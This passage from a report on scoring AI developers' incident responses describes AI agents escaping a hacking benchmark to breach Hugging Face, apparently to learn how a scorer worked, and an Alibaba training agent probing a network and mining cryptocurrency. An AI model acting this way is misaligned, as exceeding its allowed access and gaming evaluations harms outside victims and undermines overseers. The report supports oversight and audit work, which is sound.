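| Outside review with access to records | The METR and Redwood review | Any question within its scope, if the records are complete | Questions outside its scope |
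| Official investigation with power to compel | A regulator's demand for documents and testimony | Disputes that the developer would rather not help to resolve | Matters that don't bear on the legal case |

A higher level doesn't always give a better answer. For example, a victim that can produce the email it received at 9:14 has stronger evidence that it was notified than a reviewer who heard about the email in an interview.

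Official investigators can compel evidence, as the parties to California's lawsuit against OpenAI can. But investigators look for breaches of particular laws and may never publish their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe into AI labs, but an open probe is not yet evidence for or against any developer's response.

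### What METR and Redwood checked

The outside review of the Hugging Face breach covered what the agents did, not how OpenAI's staff dealt with them. Readers could easily mistake it for a check on OpenAI's response, because OpenAI mentions it in the introduction to its own report and the two came out on the same day.

OpenAI asked two AI-safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to do the investigation, according to Fortune (2026). They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with the company. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and covered which models took part, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' conduct.

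The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned corrections. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the alert of 19 July and everything OpenAI did afterwards to contain the agents. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI used their findings in writing it, so the two documents are not always independent sources where they agree.

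#### How the reviewers found the missing transcripts

The review was a much stronger check on the agents' behaviour, largely because the reviewers tested whether they had the full record. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. They then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, identified 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of the 15 messages. OpenAI searched more carefully and found them for six. When OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, the results suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

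OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple keyword search, some of which they already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 99 to an agent in the collection. They had planned one two-day visit but spent six days over three visits. If they had stopped after the first, they would have had less than a third of the evidence, and would have either written a confident-sounding history from it or admitted, as they did in their first draft, that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

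The transcripts supported Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, but the reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The reviewers relied on OpenAI's word for some other points, including that no agent had gained administrator access to the internal server before 26 June.

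#### The limits on their access and independence

The reviewers spoke to nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack. They also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They caught it making errors and judging the agents too charitably, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

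OpenAI could redact anything non-public. The reviewers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they published a statement on whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. They also disclosed that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outside reviewers, and that this influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their findings. The disclosure is admirably frank, and it is a good argument for using reviewers who don't depend on the company under review for future invitations.

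The one modest piece of evidence about response is that OpenAI handed over more of its preserved records when a test exposed a gap. The review provides no evidence that OpenAI detected, classified or escalated anything.

The security company CrowdStrike may have looked at more of the response. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI said CrowdStrike was helping to validate its understanding of the models' actions and their effect on others. OpenAI later added that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, had helped identify changes to policies and procedures. An assessor could ask which findings CrowdStrike checked. OpenAI is also conducting a separate review of how it responds to alignment incidents, which would probably be the most useful document to request.

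### Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign

Anthropic's account of a 2025 spying operation covers severe misuse by customers, which the 2026 breaches didn't test, and is much harder to check. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic wrote that it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It wrote that they had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them.

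Anthropic said that it investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. If so, it detected and contained a serious campaign and notified affected organisations. But Anthropic left out most of the timings an assessor would want. It did not say when the campaign began, so nobody can calculate how long detection took. The attackers might have lost their last account on the second day of the investigation or the tenth, and "as appropriate" could mean that Anthropic warned all 30 targets or only those with a confirmed break-in.

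Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations search their own systems for the same attacker. Others doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected a claim of thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". One of its executives also answered questions at a congressional hearing that December. Testimony to Congress carries legal risks that a blog post doesn't, but it was still the company's own account.

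The evidence the critics wanted would have revealed little about Anthropic's response, though their complaint about the attack was fair. A list of server addresses might prove that the spies existed, but it wouldn't show when Anthropic banned them. To check the response, an assessor would need the log of account suspensions and a copy of the warning from at least one organisation that received it.

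Anthropic didn't name the targets, so outsiders couldn't check its account with them, and no target appears to have publicly confirmed when it was warned. The claims about the response are therefore still self-reported, and they are less detailed than OpenAI's. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims and its sources, but it could still let an assessor contact two or three of the organisations in confidence.

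### What auditors and embedded evaluators could add

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. Several other forms of outside checking, with very different terms, are on the way.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Status |
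|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Anthropic can't block publication and can remove only narrow categories of information | Announced in October 2026, with six researchers |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Meant to be comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays, and the companies also do business together | Named as an evaluator |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | OpenAI could redact the public summary without the reviewers disclosing it | Pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
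| White House accord | Largely up to each company | Auditors are meant to be independent, but the accord is voluntary | Signed in September 2026 |
| Illinois audits | Depends on what the auditor may inspect | Depends on who appoints and pays the auditor | Annual, from 2028 |
| California's auditor registry | None from registration alone | Depends on its conditions for registration | No substitute for an audit of a particular incident |

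METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks the most useful for checking a response. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic removes something from them, METR can describe what kind of information it was and dispute the reason. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, so an evaluator could ask the engineer who was on call what happened. METR would have to decide to investigate the response as well as the models, though.

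Reviewers with better access to a developer's information can disagree with its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's document alone. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both reviews concern the models, so neither is evidence about emergency response.

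Some security practitioners doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will leave some unread. This is a strong objection to treating their work as an audit of the whole company, but it matters less for a single incident, because six people could reasonably check a few hundred timestamps and interview everyone who was on call.

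Accenture would have more staff but be less independent of Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing other significant commercial ties between embedded evaluators and the labs they assess. An assessor who relies on Accenture's findings should ask whether Accenture could lose business by criticizing Anthropic.

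Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, so the accord's auditors could eventually cover companies the public knows very little about, such as Meta. But the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they publish. If a developer gave its auditor only a polished incident report, the auditor would only be reviewing the developer's own account.

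Illinois's audits will come too late for someone judging the 2026 incidents now, unless auditors go back to old records. Once the audits begin, an assessor should check whether the auditor examined actual responses or only written procedures. California's registry could help an assessor find an auditor, but a registered auditor would still need the developer's logs.

### Checking an account that has to stay secret

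Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of an incident record. A full log might include working attack methods or passwords that still work. Sharing it with an evaluator also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit for running public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake.

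These risks justify controls on how an assessor sees the records. In OpenAI's pilot, the two evaluators worked on company devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. This protects secrets well, but the public has to trust that the summary is fair, especially because the evaluators couldn't say what OpenAI had redacted. A better arrangement would let evaluators say how many findings they left out, what kind, and whether any would change the conclusion.

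An assessor can verify many claims about a response without seeing the dangerous details. For example, they can establish that staff cancelled a credential 40 minutes after an alert without seeing the credential or learning how the agent obtained it. The developer could prepare an extract of its records with the times, roles and actions, and the assessor could compare a random sample of entries with the originals on site.

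Legal privilege can make a developer's account harder to verify. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and Anthropic can remove privileged information from publications under its agreement with METR. Companies often have good reasons to investigate through lawyers, but a developer could share its most critical findings only with its lawyers and give everyone else a milder version. In US law, privilege generally protects communications made to get legal advice, not the underlying facts. The time an engineer was paged doesn't become privileged because a lawyer later wrote it down, so an assessor can ask for the original page and interview the engineer without requesting the lawyers' analysis.

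Victims may want privacy because they fear lawsuits, embarrassment or another attack. The developer can ask their permission to share their details with one named assessor, who would confirm the date of the warning and publish nothing that identifies them. If a victim refuses, the developer might be able to show the assessor the sent message with the victim's name covered, preferably on its mail server so that the original timestamp is visible. That would confirm when the developer sent the warning, but not whether anyone read it.

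Secrecy should also have an end date. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that developers tie each restriction to a specific risk and review it later. Details of an unpatched flaw may need protection for a few weeks, and a victim's name for much longer. Disclosing when staff first noticed a problem rarely puts anyone but the developer at risk, so an assessor should expect a very good reason for withholding that information.

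## Rules for counting incidents as response evidence

After confirming what staff did in an incident, an assessor must still decide how much credit to give the developer. If staff contained a breach within an hour but took a week to tell the victim, the developer could get full credit, some credit or none, depending on the rule. Three published ratings already cover incidents or emergency plans, and each treats a well-handled incident differently.

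### How current ratings treat incidents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine AI companies. Its July edition added an indicator called "Major Safety Incidents & Response", which lists serious incidents that became public and describes how each company reacted. The indicator uses evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach.

A good response could improve a company's grade, but readers can't tell by how much. The indicator is one of nine on current harms, which include privacy and watermarking. Expert reviewers give one grade for all nine and choose their own weights.

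The institute also asked companies which of these five measures they had in place:

- a tested way to return every user to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours
- a tested way to restrict what a model can do
- at least one full live emergency drill in the past 12 months
- a written emergency plan, with a named commander and a round-the-clock roster
- a 24-hour line of communication with government agencies

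Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five. OpenAI ticked none of them, but wrote that it could roll back its models worldwide and had done so "last year", after an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering.

OpenAI was in effect asking for exercise credit. A real rollback is at least as good as a test for showing that the mechanism works, although it doesn't show whether OpenAI had held a live drill. The survey gave no rule for deciding whether a real event could stand in for a test. The institute also says that it can't verify individual company claims, so Z.ai's five ticks are bare assertions. (The index prints the same five ticks under Alibaba Cloud, which didn't return a survey. This looks like a layout mistake, but a reader could easily credit the wrong company.)

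*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does not count incidents, by design. It uses 65 weighted criteria to score what 12 companies promise in their published safety frameworks, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider". How well or badly a developer handles real emergencies does not affect its score.

SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, looked at a wider range of documents in 2024. It later narrowed the scope, partly because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described a way of searching for unknown risks in 2022, and SaferAI couldn't tell whether the company still used it. Similarly, an old incident record may not show whether a company would still respond the same way.

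The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closest to an explicit exchange rule between incidents and drills, although it rates 24 countries and no companies. For emergency response, it checks whether a country has a plan that covers AI, has arrangements for agencies to work together, has run exercises with AI scenarios, has responded to actual incidents, has carried out reviews afterwards, and has records of recovery or of checking the fixes. The ratings run from S, the highest, to D.

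To get an S, the top rating, a country needs a plan, a review, either coordination or recovery, and either an exercise or a response to an actual incident. A single exercise or incident meets the last requirement, so a country that has handled one incident can get an S without ever holding an AI exercise. The criteria don't measure how well the country responded. A country can get an A without a review if it has a plan, coordination arrangements and one handled incident. About 40% of the countries received an S or an A.

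Three of the conference's other rules would suit a company assessment. Adopting a procedure doesn't count as carrying it out, actions must fall within a fixed period (January 2024 to August 2026), and the same fact can't count twice within one indicator.

### One developer under five rules

An invented developer makes it easier to compare the possible rules. In one year it has three incidents and holds one tabletop exercise:

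- In the malware incident, staff catch a customer using a model to write malware. They ban the accounts, save the logs and write a review, but warn the intended victim two days late.
- In the break-in, an agent gets out of a hacking test and into another company's server. The victim has to phone the developer. The on-call engineer correctly rates the incident as severe and stops the agent, but doesn't wake the executive as the plan requires. Nobody writes a review.
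- In the leaked-key incident, a stranger uses an employee's access key to read a few internal files. Staff notice, cancel the key and write a short review, which is all the plan requires for such a minor incident.
- In the tabletop, managers spend an afternoon discussing the theft of a model's weights. They give the right answer every time.

| Event | Scored opportunities | Met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
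| Malware incident | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Break-in | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Leaked key | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All three incidents | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Tabletop | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Incidents and tabletop together | 22 | 18 | 82% |

#### Any incident counts

The loosest rule gives a developer credit for responding to any incident. This developer would probably submit the malware incident, which is serious enough to impress an assessor and scores 83%, and it could leave out the break-in.

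The rule works best after a large, well-known emergency, when staff are exhausted and an assessor mainly wants to spare them another exercise. Medicare's exemption for hospitals does roughly this. The assessor has few records to read and little to dispute.

However, the break-in would earn the same credit as the malware incident, even though staff missed three of the five required actions. The rule also encourages a developer to call minor events incidents and to publish whichever one makes it look best. The earlier calculation with five incidents showed that one response picked by the developer is almost no evidence of readiness.

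#### Only a documented incident counts

An assessor could count an incident only if staff used a plan, kept a record and wrote a review. Power companies and hospitals face similar requirements. At its best, this rule gets staff to write down what happened while they still remember it, and gives the assessor something to check.

But counting only reviewed incidents would reward the invented developer for its own negligence. Nobody reviewed the break-in, so it wouldn't count. The other two incidents together give the developer eight successes out of nine, or 89%, which is better than its score on all three. The rule would also give developers a reason to review their successes thoroughly and leave reviews of their failures unfinished.

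The assessor can prevent this by treating a missing review as a missed action. The incident then stays in the record with a lower score.

#### Every qualifying incident gets a score

If the developer has to include every incident, good or bad, it scores 71%. Nuclear plants work under a similar rule, and it is the best protection against selective evidence. The rule suits an organisation with many incidents, a detailed plan and an inspector who can find anything it left out.

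The rule depends heavily on who decides which incidents qualify. If the leaked key, a trivial incident, had not been counted, the developer would have met seven of 11 opportunities, or 64%. Counting it raised the developer's score by seven points. A developer under this rule has good reason to include every easy success and to find technical grounds for excluding a failure.

Incidents and drills should have separate scores, because adding drills to the incident score makes it less informative. Including the tabletop exercise raises the score from 71% to 82%, even though no participant used a computer. As with the nuclear indicator, good drill results can hide a badly handled emergency.

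#### Credit goes function by function

The same 22 opportunities tell an assessor much more when a grid shows which function each one tested.

| Function | Malware | Break-in | Leaked key | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Met | Missed | Met | Not tested |
| Classify | Met | Met | Not due | 1 of 1 met |
| Escalate | Not due | Missed | Not due | 2 of 2 met |
| Contain | Met | Met | Met | 2 of 2 met |
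| Notify | Missed | Not due | Not due | 2 of 2 met |
| Preserve evidence | Met | Not due | Not due | 1 of 1 met |
| Restore | Not due | Not due | Not due | Not tested |
| Review | Met | Missed | Met | Not tested |

Staff never had to restore anything, because no service went down in the incidents, the developer abandoned the hacking test without restarting it, and the tabletop ended before recovery began. An overall score of 82% would not show that recovery went untested.

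The grid also shows that managers gave perfect answers about escalating and notifying in the tabletop, but staff failed at each task the only time a real incident required it. An assessor should give more weight to the real failures, since a tabletop shows only what people say they would do.

This rule is most useful when an assessor needs to decide what the developer should practise next. It encourages the developer to aim its drills at gaps, because another easy tabletop exercise about containment would earn no new credit.

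The grid's main weakness is that each row contains very little evidence. One missed escalation can't show how often staff would miss others. The grid can also make a response look more orderly than it was. Staff who can contain an incident, notify a victim and save evidence on three separate occasions might fail when they have to do all three in the same hour. The developer therefore needs an occasional exercise that combines these functions.

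#### Incidents never replace drills

Under the strictest rule, the developer holds every scheduled drill no matter what emergencies it has handled. Nuclear plants do this and also score their performance in real emergencies. The rule makes most sense for catastrophes that nobody has yet faced, and it leaves a developer with no reason to exaggerate its role in an incident.

The drawback is that a team might spend the week after a real breach rehearsing the same kind of breach when it could be fixing what went wrong. An assessor who relies on drills for credit might also stop looking at incidents. The invented developer would score 100% on drills alone, in a year when it learned about a break-in from the victim. Scoring this way would reward a developer for improving its drill performance while paying little attention to its incident log.

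A combination works better than any of the five rules alone. The developer should submit every qualifying incident, the assessor should grant credit separately for each response function, and drills should cover the functions that earn no credit from incidents.

### Hard cases

#### Near misses and false alarms

Current ratings mostly treat near misses as something to report. The Future of Life Institute includes them among the events companies could share with governments or each other, and the World Internet Conference checks whether a country's reporting rules cover them. But a near miss should count as evidence of response only if somebody had to respond to it.

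If a filter blocks an agent's upload and nobody looks into it, the filter worked but there is no staff response to credit. If the block alerts an engineer who traces the agent and shuts it down, the developer should get credit for detecting, classifying and containing it. The assessor should score every near miss like this that alerted staff, so that the developer can't choose only its best ones. These scores should be kept separate from the scores for incidents, since near misses are probably more common and easier to handle.

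False alarms should count in the same way. Suppose an engineer pauses a training run because its logs suggest that an agent has reached the internet, and the logs turn out to be wrong. The engineer has still shown that they can stop a run. The assessor should judge the decision on what the engineer knew at the time, as the nuclear industry does for retracted emergencies. If the evidence was too weak to justify a pause, the classification counts as a miss. Without this rule, staff could earn credit by stopping runs at random.

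If a developer retracts a report because it was wrong, the incident should stay in the log. The assessor should withdraw credit for any action that the corrected record no longer supports.

#### Incidents that outsiders find

In 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anybody could open without a password. It held more than a million records, including users' chats. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek had no security contact, so Wiz had to send mass emails and guess at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek never replied, but somebody locked the database within about half an hour.

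DeepSeek would get credit for quick containment but not for detection. It should also have to practice receiving warnings, because a slower or less persistent researcher might have given up, and the database would have stayed open.

The nuclear industry's exception for problems that no instrument could show would be too generous for AI developers, which largely choose what to monitor. Under that exception, a developer that kept no logs of what its agents did would never be counted as having missed a signal. The assessor should count an undetected incident as a missed detection if any reasonable monitoring would have caught it.

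Detection by another team in the same company still counts as detection by the company. In a training run at Alibaba, an agent began probing the internal network and using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity before the researchers noticed, so the company should get credit for detecting it, but the researchers shouldn't.

#### One mistake at several companies

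Irregular, the testing contractor, attributed the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to the same fault. That fault should count once as a failure in test environment design, but each company's emergency response should be scored separately because each had its own staff, victims and decisions. Neither developer should get credit for anything Irregular did.

Duplicates within one company need a stricter rule. If one misconfigured machine lets an agent reach three outside companies, the developer has had one incident with three victims. Counting it as three incidents would make the evidence look more varied than it is.

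The number of victims can also distort the score. Suppose a breach affected 300 customers and the invented developer emailed all of them on time. If each email counted as a scored opportunity, the developer's score would rise from 71% to 99%. Notification should count once per incident, and the developer should get credit only if it notified every known victim by the deadline.

#### Old incidents and changed teams

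Credit for an incident should last no more than 12 months. The Future of Life Institute's survey uses the same period for drills and rollback tests. US power companies and nuclear plants have longer limits, but AI developers replace their models and tools faster. The conference's 32-month window is too long for an on-call team, though it may suit a country's laws and agencies.

Credit should end early for any function affected by a change in staff, tools or models, but remain for the others. New monitoring software, for example, would end credit for detection but not for notification.

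Failures shouldn't expire in the same way. If they did, a developer could ignore a problem for a year and start with a clean record. A failure should stay on the list until a test shows that staff can carry out the action.

#### Bad responses and good repairs

Developers often announce improvements after a poor response, but the assessor should still count the failure because it shows how staff responded. If the improvements work, they may show how staff would respond next time.

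The Future of Life Institute gives the example of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's earlier conversations with ChatGPT and recommended alerting the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police, and the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI said the first account "did not meet its threshold of a credible or imminent plan". After the attack, it apologised, loosened its criteria for contacting the police and promised a direct point of contact for Canadian law enforcement.

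If the reports are right, employees detected the danger and told others about it. OpenAI should get no credit for notification, even if the account fell below the company's threshold and no notification was due. In that case, the fault was in the plan. The new point of contact should earn credit once somebody has tested it, for example by sending a practice referral at night and timing the reply.

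xAI's experience shows why the test is necessary. In January 2026, after its Grok model had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, xAI announced that it had blocked such edits through Grok's account on X. According to the institute, investigators then found that people could still make the images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. An assessor who accepted the announcement would have credited a repair that left another route open.

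### Whether credit encourages incidents or silence

One objection to incident credit is that it rewards developers for having incidents, since a careless company gets to skip some drills that a careful company with no breaches has to hold. This seems unfair, but few companies would choose a breach to avoid a drill. A drill might take a few days of staff time, while a breach can bring lawsuits, lost customers and a pause in training.

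A bigger problem is that a developer can easily relabel minor events as incidents. The assessor can prevent this by letting an incident replace a drill only if it was at least as severe as the drill's scenario. They should also judge prevention separately from response. The break-in could then count heavily against the invented developer for letting the agent out, but still earn it some credit for stopping the agent. The World Internet Conference similarly allows one fact to support several indicators.

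A developer that has had no incidents must be able to earn the same credit through drills. Otherwise the assessor would reward developers for bad luck or poor security.

The opposite objection is that scoring failures will discourage developers from reporting them. The hypothetical developer's score would rise from 71% to 89% if it hid the break-in. If a public ranking or a large contract depended on that score, some managers would be tempted to hide such incidents.

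Hiding a failure should therefore have much worse consequences for a developer than reporting one. A developer that reported a failure would have to run another drill. If the assessor discovered that a developer had concealed an incident, the developer would lose credit for all its incidents that year, because the assessor could no longer trust that the list was complete. The public result could show which drills the developer still has to run and leave out the percentage.

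This rule only works if the assessor has a reasonable chance of finding hidden incidents, for instance by sampling alerts and asking outsiders. Developers would still have other reasons to stay silent. For example, a frank account of a failure may help someone sue the developer, which could worry its lawyers more than any rating. These are predictions about incentives, so the first assessors to use the rule should check whether reporting falls.

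### A proposed checklist

The checklist below is a proposal that draws on the rules other industries use and on the incidents of 2025 and 2026. The 12-month limit and the boundaries between levels of credit are judgments that may well change with experience.

1. Name the drill that the incident would replace, including the kind of emergency, its severity and whether staff would operate real systems.
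2. Get a list of all incidents from the past 12 months, along with every near miss that alerted staff. Look for omissions. If the developer concealed an incident, give no incident credit that year.
3. Group incidents that share a cause, so that one mistake doesn't count several times.
4. Find the plan as it stood before each incident and list the actions that were due under each function.
5. Mark each action as met, missed, not due or done by somebody else. Judge decisions on what staff knew at the time.
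6. Record what supports each mark, from a bare assertion up to outside review.
7. Note any change in staff, tools or models that would affect a function.
8. Grant credit separately for each function, using the table.

| Credit | When to grant it | Drill still owed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The developer's own staff met every action due, in the same kind of emergency and one at least as severe as the drill's scenario. Original records or the affected party confirm it, and nothing relevant has changed. | None for this function until the next scheduled drill |
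| Partial | Staff met every action due, but the emergency was milder or of another kind, or the only evidence is a detailed account by the developer. | A short operational exercise of this function that supplies whatever was missing |
| None | The function was never needed, staff missed an action and haven't passed a retest, somebody else did the work, the credit has expired, or the developer offers only a bare assertion. | A full operational exercise of this function, without warning if it tests detection |

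If staff pass a retest after a failure, the retest counts as the drill for that function, so the developer doesn't have to run another. The original failure stays in the incident score.

A developer still has to run some drills, however much credit it earns. It should hold an operational exercise once a year on a serious emergency it hasn't faced, such as stolen weights or the sudden withdrawal of its main model. The exercise should continue through recovery and require staff to carry out several functions at once.

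Suppose the hypothetical developer asks to skip its yearly operational exercise on an agent that escapes from a test. The break-in was the same kind of emergency and just as severe. If the victim's records agree with the developer's, the developer gets full credit for classifying and containing. It gets partial credit for preserving evidence, because staff preserved evidence only in the malware incident, and no credit for detecting, escalating, notifying, restoring or reviewing.

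The developer could make up most of this shortfall with one unannounced exercise on a Saturday night. An organiser would plant signs of an escaped agent on a replica system and see whether staff notice, wake the executive, call a stand-in for the victim, save the logs and restore the system safely. The developer would also need to run an operational exercise on stolen weights, since its managers have only talked through that scenario. It must still write the overdue review of the break-in, which doesn't require a drill.
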